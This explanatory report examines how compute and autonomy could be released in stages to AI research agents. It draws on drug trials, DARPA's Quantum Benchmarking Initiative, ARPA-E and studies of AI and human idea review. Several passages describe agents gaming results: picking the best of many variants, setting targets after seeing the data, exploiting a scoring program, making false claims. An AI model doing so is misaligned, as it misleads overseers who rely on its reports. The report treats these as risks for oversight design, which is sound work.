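# Stage-gated release of compute and autonomy to AI research agents

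## What is released in stages, and why

Stage-gated release rations computing power and autonomy among research projects run by AI systems. An AI system may start small experiments without approval, but it gets more computing power or autonomy only after someone else has checked an intermediate result. Drug developers and DARPA, the US military's research agency, fund research by people in a similar way.

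Research agents are AI systems that propose, run and interpret experiments over many steps with limited human direction. Anthropic has built one for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Several copies of Anthropic's Claude model work on one problem in parallel, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The copies propose ideas, run experiments, analyse the results, and share findings and code with each other.

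An AI research agent uses accelerator time and model tokens. Accelerator time is the hours its experiments occupy on GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text the agent reads and writes while it plans, codes and interprets results. The mix varies widely between tasks. A literature survey uses many tokens and almost no accelerator time, while a ten-line change to a training program may use few tokens and then a week on a cluster.

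The obvious way to add an agent's use of tokens and experiments together is to measure both in money. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, did this in July 2026 with its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become…* describes the first trial. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, and each of six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run on tokens and experiments combined. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors spend about $2,500 for every one percent of speedup, and most of their hours went into ideas that did not work.

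### Why ideas outrun compute

The September report in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median OpenAI researcher's agent use at more than $600 a day in mid-August and the 90th percentile at more than $7,000. The November instalment gave $2,400 and $23,000 for October, so the median roughly quadrupled in two months. Both reports price tokens at API list rates, the rates outside customers pay, so OpenAI's real cost may differ. The figures exclude the accelerators on which the agents' experiments ran.

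OpenAI estimates that the share of research tasks that agents finish on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 35% on those that involved launching one and 25% on those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press account, reports OpenAI's caution that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the models improved. It also reports that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least sixteen.

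People cannot read everything that so many agents produce. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Compute is also scarce, so time given to one experiment keeps another waiting. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and its September report includes an example of how tight the supply is. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and over the following week the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other work onto the free GPUs almost immediately, and the increase in that work offset about 85% of the drop.

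DeBardeleben (2026), a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that agents can improve the analysis behind a choice, but reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. This partly concedes the objection that if agents reason so easily, they should also be able to judge ideas easily and clear the queue themselves. In AI research, the missing measurement is usually a training run, which requires compute.

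The problem has a compact mathematical form. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, write f(x) for the score that an idea x earns once somebody has turned it into a working program and tested it, and c(x) for the cost of doing so. With a total budget N, the agent should pick ideas x₁, …, xₙ so as to

maximise the largest of f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), subject to c(x₁) + … + c(xₙ) ≤ N.

Only the best idea counts, so a failed idea does no harm beyond using up resources. But an idea's value f(x) is unknown until the cost of testing it, c(x), has been spent. Choi and colleagues observe that proposing an idea takes few resources compared with getting reliable evidence about it. From here on, a bet is one research idea together with the compute spent on testing it, and its compute budget is the most it may use, in GPU-hours or dollars.

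### Arguing first or testing first

Grant panels mostly ask for prior justification, an argument that a reviewer must accept before the research may run. DeBardeleben describes a good version for scarce laboratory instruments. A request should name the uncertainty at stake and explain how each possible result would change the programme. Prior justification uses no accelerator time, and it can catch a dangerous or pointless experiment before it runs.

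Its weakness is that nobody can tell at proposal time whether a hypothesis is correct, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, points out. Human or AI judges instead rate how novel and plausible the hypothesis is, and a false one can score well on both. Review also costs more than the experiment when the experiment is small. Suppose a reviewer's time is worth $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for human labour in its speedrun trial, and a GPU-hour costs $3. A ten-minute experiment on eight GPUs then costs $4, and an hour of review costs $150.

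The alternative is to run the experiment and judge the agent's choice by the result. This is most appealing when the agent's judgment comes from training on outcomes. For example, developers could let an agent choose thousands of experiments, score each choice by its result, and use reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score) to shift the agent toward choices that scored well. This training would shape the agent's explanations only where writing them improved its choices. The agent could therefore become good at choosing experiments without being able to justify them persuasively, much as an experienced engineer can tell that a design is wrong well before being able to say why. A reviewer who insisted on reasons would reject the agent's best ideas. If the training had at any point rewarded persuasive writing, the reviewer would have the opposite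 problem of weak ideas that were argued well.

The evidence that current agents can choose good experiments is mixed at best. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) defines taste as the judgment of which experiments are worth running before their outcomes are known, and it found limited evidence that agents' rankings improve the choice. OpenAI staff still think they pick promising directions better than the models do, though one doubted that this would last. Agents look somewhat better at forecasting. *TasteVal* (2026) treats prediction as part of taste, because a researcher who can predict an experiment's result need not run it. It finds that, when predicting the scores of machine-learning experiments, models have closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess (the last score, repeated) and the error that no forecaster could remove. If the trend held, they would close 90% of the gap by about October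 2030.

Judging the agent by results means that nobody needs to settle this question beforehand. Its good bets pass, and its bad ones fail while they are still small. But this holds only if the agent does not control the whole budget or mark its own work, and two experiments suggest that it should do neither.

In *MLS-Bench* (2026), agents working on pretraining, the first and most expensive phase of building a language model, normally got three full runs of a model with 345 million parameters. When the experimenters let the agents divide the compute from the first two runs as they liked, performance generally fell, even though the agents had strictly more options. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars in API credits and compute, and six days to work. The agents developed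 reasonable hypotheses but dropped them after tests on small datasets that were too weak to be conclusive. Both runs ended with more than half of the API budget unspent, according to the team's summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. These are only two cases, but they show that overspending is not the only risk, because an agent can also give up too early after a bad test.

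### An optimizer idea, from ten minutes to a week

An invented example shows how the parts of a staged scheme fit together. A research agent has an idea for a new optimizer, the rule by which a model's parameters change after each training step. If the idea is good, a model will reach the same quality in fewer steps. The scheme determines how the agent gets from this hunch to a week on a cluster, which at $3 per GPU-hour costs as much as about 32,000 ten-minute runs.

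| Stage | Spending limit | Permissions | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes on 8 GPUs (about $4) | Edit the optimizer code inside a sandbox | Baseline quality in 5% fewer steps, on a tiny model |
| 2 | 1 day on 8 GPUs (about $580) | Also change the training settings and work overnight without approval | At least 3% fewer steps, on a model ten times larger |
| 3 | 1 week on 256 GPUs (about $129,000) | Also launch jobs across the cluster, with a person on call | At least 3% fewer steps, at a size close to real use |

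Each row is a stage, a period of work with its own spending limit and permissions. The permissions make up the agent's autonomy level, meaning the actions it may take and the time it may work without human approval. The spending limit and autonomy rise together in this table, but they could be raised separately. The ten-minute run falls within the small-bet allowance, which is the compute an agent may spend on bets below a fixed size without justifying them first, so the agent runs it.

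The last column lists the milestones, which are the results a bet must reach to pass. They are stated in advance because an agent that sets its target after seeing the data can nearly always find one it has met.

Suppose the agent reports a saving of 7% from stage 1. The result is verified only once a party other than the agent that gains from it has reproduced or checked it. A separate checker takes the code and retrains the tiny model several times with new random seeds, the starting numbers that fix the chance elements of a run. It then compares the results with a well-tuned version of the old optimizer. This check is needed because an agent that tries forty variants and reports the best one will often report a gain that is due to chance. The Decoder reports that in METR's speedrun trial, verification showed the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to be random noise, while GPT-5.5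 and Opus 4.8 had made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent.

In the example, the checker measures 5.5% and the bet reaches a gate, the decision between two stages. The four possible outcomes are promote, repeat, hold and stop. At 5.5% the decision is to promote, and the agent gets its day on eight GPUs. If stage 2 then gives 2.8%, but the runs vary enough that the true figure might well be above 3%, the sensible decision is to repeat the stage with more seeds. If the repeat gives a solid 3.4% but the cluster is full, the bet goes on hold. If the gain instead disappears in the larger model, the bet stops, at a total cost of under $600 plus the checker's runs.

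Gates make two kinds of mistake. A false pass promotes a bet that has no value, and in the example the worst one wastes $129,000. A false stop ends a bet that would have succeeded with more compute or time. False stops are harder to notice, since nobody runs the experiment that would expose them. For example, some optimizers might help only in large models, and stage 1 would stop all of them. The tiny model is a surrogate measure, a quick measurement used in place of the slow outcome that matters, and the scheme can be no better than the surrogate is at predicting that outcome. In some research, no smaller experiment predicts the outcome, and only a decisive run, a single large experiment, can settle the question.

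### What laboratories have published

A short search found no laboratory that has published a complete scheme of this kind, with an allowance for small speculative projects, stages with stated budgets, independent verification at every gate, and autonomy that grows with the agent's track record. Several working parts of such a scheme exist.

In AIM, a system by Choi and colleagues at Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Wisconsin-Madison, a Solution Auditor checks each finished experiment for four faults: a trivial solution, a departure from the task, a departure from the idea under test, and a score gained by exploiting the scoring program. If the only fault is that the code tested a different idea, the auditor rewrites the idea to match and keeps the score. It throws out results with any of the other faults, and the compute they used still counts against the budget. A Resource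 Planner then decides how many ideas to test side by side in the next round. On ten benchmark tasks in two groups, AIM beat the strongest rival system by 1.6 percentage points in one group and 4.9 in the other. But every experiment gets an equal share of the budget, so a promising idea can get more attempts and variations but not a larger run. The auditor is also part of the same automated system whose results it audits.

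DeBardeleben comes closer on autonomy. He proposes that agents carry out low-risk work alone, while a separate review decides what the programme accepts as evidence. The limit on what agents may do alone would move as evidence about them accumulates. He would also allow broad computational search where it takes few resources, but require a stronger case before an idea reaches a scarce facility. The proposal includes no thresholds or trial.

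Inside the companies, people still decide whether research moves to the next stage. According to OpenAI's September report, humans judge which ideas to pursue and whether to scale them up, and high-level planning is a minimal share of what agents write. METR found that human researchers were in control of the process at Anthropic too, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. OpenAI's report leaves out what result a researcher must see before a small experiment becomes a large one, and who has to confirm it.

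## What drug development and DARPA programs offer as models

Drug companies and DARPA both have working answers to two questions that OpenAI's report leaves open: what result releases the next sum of money, and who has to confirm it. Drug development has the longer record and the better statistics. US law requires a company to file laboratory and animal evidence with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it gives a new compound to people, and to get the FDA's approval before it sells the drug. Between these two steps are three phases of human trials.

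### From phase 1 to approval

Phase 1 tests whether a drug is safe, usually on a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 tests whether it works against a particular disease, usually on a few hundred patients. Phase 3 tests it on a larger population, often thousands of patients, and compares it with existing treatments, which makes it medicine's closest equivalent to a decisive run. The FDA then decides from the evidence whether to approve the drug, though it sometimes approves one earlier based on a surrogate measure.

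Trial costs rise with the number of patients. Bringing one new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion, up from $1.5 billion a decade earlier, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Disruptive Innovation and Transformation of the Drug Discovery and Development Enterprise*. The estimate includes spending on drugs that fail, as most do. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, traced 21,143 compounds through trials from 2000 to 2015, counting a drug once for each disease a company tested it on. The other large dataset, from the US biotechnology trade association BIO, covers 7,455 development programmes between 2006 and 2015.

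| Phase | What the trials test | Share moving on, Wong and colleagues | Share moving on, BIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety | 66.4% | 63.2% |
| 2 | Effect on one disease | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| 3 | Effect in larger populations and against alternatives | 59.0% | 49.6% |
| Phase 1 to approval | | 13.8% | 9.6% |

Some copies of the article print 58.3% for phase 2, which cannot be right because the article's own rates for nine groups of diseases average 48.6% when weighted by the number of programmes in each group. In their *Corrigendum* (2018), Wong, Siah and Lo blame a formatting fault in Excel for errors in the phase 2 figures.

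The three rates in the Wong column multiply to 19%, well above the 13.8% at the bottom, because some programmes were still running when the data ended. A drug in the middle of phase 3 counts as a pass in phases 1 and 2, but the overall rate leaves it out. Missing records make an even bigger difference. If a drug has phase 1 and phase 3 trials on record but no phase 2, Wong and colleagues infer that it passed phase 2. The usual method counts only recorded transitions, and on the same data it gives an overall rate of 6.9%, half of theirs. A laboratory that wants to report how many of its agents' bets succeed will also have to decide how to treat unfinished bets and gaps in the logs.

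The averages also cover a tenfold range, from 3.4% for cancer drugs to 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases. A phase's pass rate also depends on the gate before it. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* explains that each investment decision changes the mix of candidates in the next trial by selecting which ones go on. If companies let more weak drugs through from phase 2, the phase 3 pass rate would fall even if phase 3 did not change.

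The law fixes the two ends of the process, but the sponsor, the company that pays for the trials and gains from the drug, controls the gates in between. In these statistics, a drug passes a phase when its sponsor goes on to the next one. The sponsor can drop a drug that met every target, perhaps because a rival's drug looks better, or press on with one that barely worked. The FDA can halt a dangerous trial, but it doesn't choose which drugs deserve a phase 3, and the full independent review comes only at the end. This makes the process less reassuring than the law suggests. Until the final review, the sponsor is restrained by having to spend its own money on the next trial and by the fact that the FDA will eventually read the results.

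Trial registration also makes it hard for a company to run several trials and show only the best. Wong and colleagues note that a 2007 US law requires companies to register their clinical trials, and that major medical journals publish only trials registered in advance. A research agent that had to register each variant before running it would likewise find it hard to show only its best result.

### Chorus and cheap early evidence

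*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, which reports BIO's figures, calls Phase 2 the "killing ground" for new drugs. By the time a drug fails there, its sponsor has paid for years of preparation. Some of that preparation, such as working out how to manufacture the drug in bulk, is useful only if the drug works.

Eli Lilly set up a unit called Chorus to find out sooner whether a drug works. *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a small, operationally independent organisation inside the company. Chorus takes a drug from the choice of a candidate molecule to clinical proof of concept, the first evidence in patients that the drug has its intended effect. It aims to run only the few experiments that bear on this question and postpone the rest. Its independence helps because a team that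 expects to run phase 3 has an incentive to advance the drug to that stage.

A hypothetical example shows what a unit like this has to get right. Suppose a company has 100 drugs ready for phase 2. Phase 2 costs $40 million per drug, and phase 3 costs another $150 million. Without any early test, 50 of the drugs would fail phase 2, 20 would fail phase 3 and 30 would reach the market. Giving every drug a $10 million early test costs $1 billion. If the test exposes half of the failures of each kind, the company avoids 35 phase 2 trials and 10 phase 3 trials, which would have cost $2.9 billion.

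But suppose the test also stops three of the 30 good drugs. The company saves the cost of their trials too, so it is $2.47 billion better off before subtracting the value of those drugs. That is about $820 million per good drug stopped. If the average good drug would have been worth more than that, the company should have skipped the test. This is hard to judge because the company can calculate its savings from its accounts but can only guess at the value of drugs it never finished.

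For the optimizer idea described earlier, the first test uses so little compute compared with the last stage that the amount hardly matters. The test's value depends almost entirely on how many good ideas fail it on the tiny model.

### One manager and a set of numbers

DARPA puts much more weight on individual judgment. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues write that in the "ARPA model", which other agencies have copied from DARPA, the person in charge of a program designs it, selects the projects and actively manages them. They think the model suits mission-oriented research on technologies whose performance has only started to improve.

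A program manager, who is a scientist or engineer on a short-term appointment, runs each DARPA program. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, explain that these managers may ask outside experts for opinions but need not follow them. At ARPA-E, the energy agency that Congress modelled on DARPA, the equivalent staff serve three-year terms. Because they cannot make a career there, they don't need to build up a record of safe choices.

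DARPA screens proposals with the Heilmeier questions, named after George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s. Autonomy Global's *Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* (2026) reports a four-question version that the current director, Stephen Winchell, gave in May 2026. Applicants have to state their goal without jargon, describe how people pursue it today, identify the technical insight that makes their approach better, and name the metrics that would prove or disprove their hypothesis. The longer traditional list also covers cost, duration and the "mid-term and final exams" that will check for success, so applicants name milestones before they receive any money.

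DARPA programs commonly run in phases, with numerical targets, called go/no-go metrics, for advancing to the next. ARPA-E also set numerical targets for BEEST, its early battery program. In 2010 it asked for electric-vehicle batteries that stored more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and 300 per litre, at a system cost of $250 per kilowatt-hour or less. Lithium-ion systems then typically cost between $800 and $1,200 per kilowatt-hour. ARPA-E put $35 million into ten teams.

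The agency sets targets like these, so a team can't choose one it already knows it can meet. The targets also describe what a battery would need to do to be useful, whereas a target of "10% better than last year" rewards progress that may never lead to a useful battery. An AI laboratory could set its milestones the same way, by working back from how much a new optimizer would have to save to be worth adopting.

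### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI), which has run since mid-2024, resembles a stage-gated compute scheme closely enough to examine in detail. It tests whether anyone can build an industrially useful quantum computer by 2033, meaning one whose computations are worth more than the machine costs. DARPA lists the award ceilings and the participating companies, and its call for new entrants, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), gives the length and content of each stage.

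| Stage | Planned length | Award ceiling | What the reviewers examine | Companies, 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | $1 million | The concept for a complete machine | 2 |
| B | About 12 months | $15 million | The development plan, its risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | 7 |
| C | About 36 months | $300 million | Components, prototypes and the final design | 6 |

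The ceiling rises by a factor of 15 at the first gate and 20 at the second, partly because the stages get longer. Per month of work, it rises from about $170,000 to $1.25 million and then to $8.3 million, roughly a sevenfold increase each time. The budget in the optimizer example grew more than a hundredfold at each gate, so a mistaken promotion there would waste far more relative to the previous stage's budget.

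DARPA releases the award for a stage in parts. In stage A, it pays up to $150,000 after the opening meeting, up to $500,000 after a design review in month four and up to $350,000 for the final report in month six. IonQ, one of the companies in stage C, announced an agreement worth up to $300 million, but any money beyond the first sum depends on future appropriations and DARPA's further decisions.

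DARPA uses a separate team to judge the companies' work. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the team's members come from government laboratories, including Los Alamos, and from federally funded research institutions, and that they act as independent testers and devil's advocates. First-round awards are small for firms that have raised billions, so access to this team is much of what a company gains by taking part. During stage A, the team also presents its own understanding of the company's design before the company delivers its final report. This takes little effort and protects against false stops, because the company can correct anything the team has misread.

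The gates in QBI set an absolute standard. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) says that the initiative is not a competition and that several companies, one or none may eventually show a path to a useful machine. A stronger rival therefore doesn't cause a company to fail. An AI laboratory with a full cluster can't promise compute to every bet that passes its gate, but it can still judge each bet against its own milestone and hold those that pass until compute is available.

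QBI also includes a reversed stop. Its pilot program gave preliminary grants to four companies, and only Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached the final stage. Atom Computing and a firm called QC82 failed to meet DARPA's criteria, according to The Quantum Insider's *DARPA is Planning to Expand Quantum Benchmarking Initiative*. Atom Computing later entered the main program, where DARPA promoted it to stage B in November 2025 and to stage C in October 2026. Either the company improved its design or the first decision was a false stop, and it is hard to tell which from outside. In both cases, letting the company apply again repaired the harm from the first decision.

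It is still unknown how well the gates separate good designs from bad ones. Four of the 11 companies that entered stage B in November 2025 are now in stage C. DARPA still lists the other seven in stage B and has not publicly stopped any of them.

The first two gates also depend mostly on documents. A company passes stage A with a concept and stage B with a plan, though IonQ says it supplied data from prototype hardware in both. When four companies entered stage C, QBI's managing director, Micah Stoutimore, said, "Stage C is where we begin moving from plans to proof," according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. This order makes sense for quantum computers, where a plan takes months to write and the machine takes years to build. For research agents, a small experiment may take no longer than writing the plan for it, so a laboratory that copies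 QBI should copy stage C's tests and start them much earlier.

### What managers did with their discretion

There is little evidence that DARPA's methods work. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure* (Issues in Science and Technology), an official with 11 years at agencies like DARPA recalls how little anyone knew about what made them succeed. The best data come from ARPA-E, which gave researchers access to its internal records.

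Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used those records to study what happened to projects after they won funding. ARPA-E's staff could abandon a project, or shrink or extend its budget or timeline. Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone* adds that a manager could quickly end a project that failed to progress. Goldstein and Kearney found that staff changed projects often, mostly their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong.

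When staff cut a project's budget or timeline, it was less likely to produce short-term research outputs than a project that ended up about the same size without a cut. It isn't clear from this comparison whether managers had picked out the weak projects or the cuts themselves did the harm. Cuts could do harm because a team that plans for three years of work and gets two may have little to show. Goldstein and Kearney take the more favourable view, that active management combined with a high tolerance for risk at the start can make public research funding more productive.

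ARPA-E's record therefore supports using gates to limit losses more than it supports using them to identify the best projects. A stage-gated compute scheme needs to do both, because it is meant to move compute toward the few projects that deserve a lot of it.

Strict stopping rules can also discourage the research an agency most wants. In the National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, an expert committee cites the economist Gustavo Manso's work on rewarding innovation. Short-term pay for performance and firm termination rules suit small improvements to a known technology. Searching for a new one produces many early failures, so it requires tolerance for failure and a long horizon. The committee concluded that ARPA-E used some of both approaches. It considered active management important but not a guarantee of success.

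The 2024 study by Goldstein and Kearney examined initial funding decisions at ARPA-E. The agency collects reviewers' scores for every full proposal, but the program director decides what to recommend, and the agency nearly always agrees. In data from 2009 to 2015, directors chose about half of the funded projects despite low scores. They favoured proposals that divided the reviewers, especially when at least one reviewer strongly supported them. On short-term measures, the low-scoring projects did as well on average as the others.

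This shows that funding only the highest-scoring projects would have excluded many that performed normally. Reviewers' scores may still be useful, because the directors had picked these projects from a large pool of low-scoring ones, and nobody knows how the rest would have done. The study is a working paper that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Kearney works for an investor in some companies that ARPA-E has funded.

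### Cooper's gates and their critics

Product developers know the general method as Stage-Gate. The management researcher Robert Cooper described it in 1990, after years of studying why some new products succeed and others fail. A project passes through a series of stages, from early investigation to launch. At each gate the team hands over an agreed set of deliverables, and senior managers judge them against stated criteria and make one of four decisions: go, kill, hold or recycle. The optimizer example called these promote, stop, hold and repeat.

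Cooper's method gives managers regular chances to end projects that would otherwise continue by default, but critics argue that it ends or distorts the wrong ones. *Stage-Gate Controls, Learning Failure, and Adverse Effect on Novel New Products* (Sethi and Iqbal, 2008) found that strictly enforcing gate criteria made projects less flexible. Teams on inflexible projects then failed to learn from what they discovered during development, and their novel products did worse in the market.

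A team might promise a feature for the next gate, then learn halfway through the stage that customers want something else. Changing course would mean missing the criterion, so the team delivers the feature. The criteria for a routine product are probably right, because the company has made many like it, but managers write the criteria for a novel product when they know least about it.

Cooper's later versions of the method make the gates more flexible. Managers can approve a project conditionally, let stages overlap, use fewer gates for small projects and vary the criteria by project type. This answers much of the objection, since a team can propose a new target when it learns something. But every exception gives the team a chance to argue its way past a gate, and agents can produce arguments with almost no effort. One compromise is to let an agent change a milestone until the run that will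 test it begins.

### What carries over to research agents

A drug candidate is the same molecule in phase 3 as in phase 1, so the phase 1 evidence still applies, but a research idea changes as the agent works on it. Suppose the optimizer passes stage 1 but becomes unstable in the larger model, and the agent fixes this by rewriting half of the update rule. The verified saving of 5.5% was measured with the old rule and may not apply to the new one. Repeating the early tests would not be feasible for a drug, but here a checker could repeat the stage 1 test on the new version for about $4 a run. Each verified result should therefore be recorded with the exact version of the code that produced it, and after a large change the idea should go through the cheap tests again.

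Human applicants also have something to lose. In stage C, DARPA pays a company at most half of what the company spends each year on developing its quantum computer, so the company has to risk its own money. A scientist who exaggerates to a program manager may not get another contract, and colleagues will hear why. An agent uses only the laboratory's compute and has no career to protect. Unless somebody keeps a record, nothing connects a copy that starts a new project to the last copy's false claims. The laboratory has to create consequences itself, for example by checking more results and by making future budgets depend on how well earlier claims held up.

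The number of submissions is another difference. QBI has evaluated just over 20 organisations since mid-2024, and a panel of experts can study each one for months. A group of research agents could submit 20 ideas in an afternoon. Expert panels could still review submissions at the most expensive gate, but automated checks would have to handle most of the earlier gates.

Drug development and DARPA programs offer rules for releasing more money to work that has already begun. The largest gap in both models is at the start, because both require justification before work begins. A drug company needs laboratory and animal evidence before phase 1. A newcomer to QBI sends an abstract, and DARPA judges whether the approach is technically plausible and whether the team can carry it out. If DARPA invites a full proposal, the company gives a one-hour presentation and then answers questions for up to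 two hours. Even ARPA-E's directors, who can overrule the reviewers, choose among written proposals.

They have good reasons, since Phase 1 puts people at risk and a first DARPA award can reach $1 million. If five reviewers each spend three hours on a presentation at $150 an hour, the session costs $2,250, or about 0.2% of that award. The same money would pay for 560 of the ten-minute optimizer runs.

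## Letting small bets run without justification

A million-dollar award is worth reviewing and a $4 run is not, so review must become worthwhile at some size in between. A review is worthwhile only if the laboratory expects it to prevent more spending than the review costs plus the value of the good ideas that reviewers wrongly reject.

### When a review pays for itself

Write c for the cost of a bet and r for the cost of reviewing it. The reviewer refuses the bet with probability q. With probability m, the bet is a good one and the reviewer refuses it anyway. If a good idea is worth V to the laboratory, review pays when

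q × c > r + m × V.

A realistic figure for r is $50. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid experts that much per review in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, and each review took 52.5 minutes on average. The experts were reading finished projects, so a review of a short proposal could cost less.

For a $3 experiment, a $50 review can never pay. Even a reviewer who refused every proposal would save only $3 each time.

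Now suppose an experiment costs $5,000 and half of all proposals are good. An imaginary expert refuses 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, so q is 35% and m is 5%. On average, the review prevents $1,750 of spending and costs $50, for a net saving of $1,700. But it stops a good idea one time in twenty, so it pays only if a good idea is worth less than $34,000. A small speedup to an internal tool is probably worth less than that, while a better optimizer for a company's largest training runs is worth far more, so even at $5,000, review suits routine work better than long shots.

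### How well anyone judges an idea before it runs

The imaginary expert is right fairly often. The evidence on real reviewers is less encouraging.

Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each to carry out, which took them 103 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24 of the ideas, and human researchers the other 19. Experts had already scored the written ideas. New reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing whether an idea came from the agent or a person. On a ten-point scale, the average overall score fell from 5.4 to 3.4 for the AI ideas and from 4.6 to 4.0 for the human ideas.

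The early scores mostly didn't pick out the ideas that scored well once finished. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after it was carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With so few ideas, a modest real correlation could have gone unnoticed. Si and colleagues found that the early reviewers often assumed the method would work. Once there were results to read, reviewers also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and high computing costs. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, so the finding may not extend to training experiments.

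AI reviewers would be cheap but may be unreliable. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, with the results removed. The models had to judge whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis, and the benchmark compared their judgments with the soundness scores ICLR's reviewers had given the full papers. With an ordinary prompt, the models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. A strict prompt, which told them to refuse anything not clearly strong, cut this to 19.9%, but the models then recognised only 36.2% of the sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 refused every proposal.

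The conference reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak. Stronger models now exist and may do better.

The models' error rates show what AI review would be worth if it cost nothing. The table again assumes that half of all proposals are good. It also treats every sound proposal as good, which is a simplification because a sound experiment can still be pointless. The last two columns give the value of a good idea below which review is worthwhile.

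| Reviewer | Weak ideas refused | Sound ideas refused | Break-even value, $3 bet | Break-even value, $5,000 bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary expert at $50 | 60% | 10% | Never pays | $34,000 |
| Average of 12 models, ordinary prompt | 26% | 8% | $13 | $21,000 |
| Average of 12 models, strict prompt | 80% | 64% | $7 | $11,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary prompt | 28% | 3% | $33 | $55,000 |

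Claude Opus 4.6 caught only slightly more weak ideas than the average model, but it has the highest break-even values because it rarely rejected good ones. A reviewer like this could help filter expensive bets, but for a $3 bet, even a free review does harm if a good idea is worth more than about $33.

Human experts also disagree with each other. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examines how researchers and AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, spending about six minutes on each. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After the researchers discussed their scores in pairs, agreement was 68% on the judgments they felt strongly confident about.

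Baig and colleagues then built a test from 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident that one was clearly better. They estimate that other researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance. These figures measure agreement with researchers' opinions. Nobody ran the projects, so it's unknown whether the researchers preferred the better ones.

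### Running all 415 experiments

In October 2026, Kanke tried the alternative of running every proposal. His rTaste study gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing and their code. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments as a single agent and another five as a team of copies. Before any experiment ran, the agent or team registered a threshold for each one, gave the probability that the result would pass it, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were.

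A separate model then implemented every experiment, including those ranked last, with at most 45 minutes on a machine with one GPU. The study reran the code on a fresh machine, and three AI models audited the results. One of the 84 sessions produced nothing because the model's provider refused the requests, which left 415 experiments.

The auditors judged 194 of them, or 47%, to be sound, valuable and new. An experiment was sound if it followed its registration and produced valid evidence, and new if neither of two further AI judges found close prior work. Most experiments stayed near the original paper, and only 73 of the 194 both went beyond it and tested something few researchers would have thought of.

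A single agent's set of five experiments cost about $15, or about $3 each, including the agent's own model calls and the reruns. A team's set cost about $24 and was not clearly better. For the price of one $50 review, a single agent could run about 16 experiments, of which six or seven would be sound, valuable and new. Working alone, GPT-6.1 Sol produced 30 such experiments per $100, while Muse Spark 1.3 produced two.

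The agents could predict their results to some extent. Kanke measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed the threshold, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, while using the pass rate from the other papers as the prediction for every experiment would have scored 0.240. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the registrations, predicted about as well as the agent that had searched the literature and designed the experiments.

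The agents' rankings were less useful. An agent's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of sessions, compared with 20% expected from a random pick. Taking the experiment that the agent had written down first did about as well, with a difference of 3 percentage points in favour of the agent's ranking (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). Agents tended to write down the obvious experiment first and then rank it first. A laboratory that ran only first choices would save four fifths of the running costs, but it would mostly get obvious experiments.

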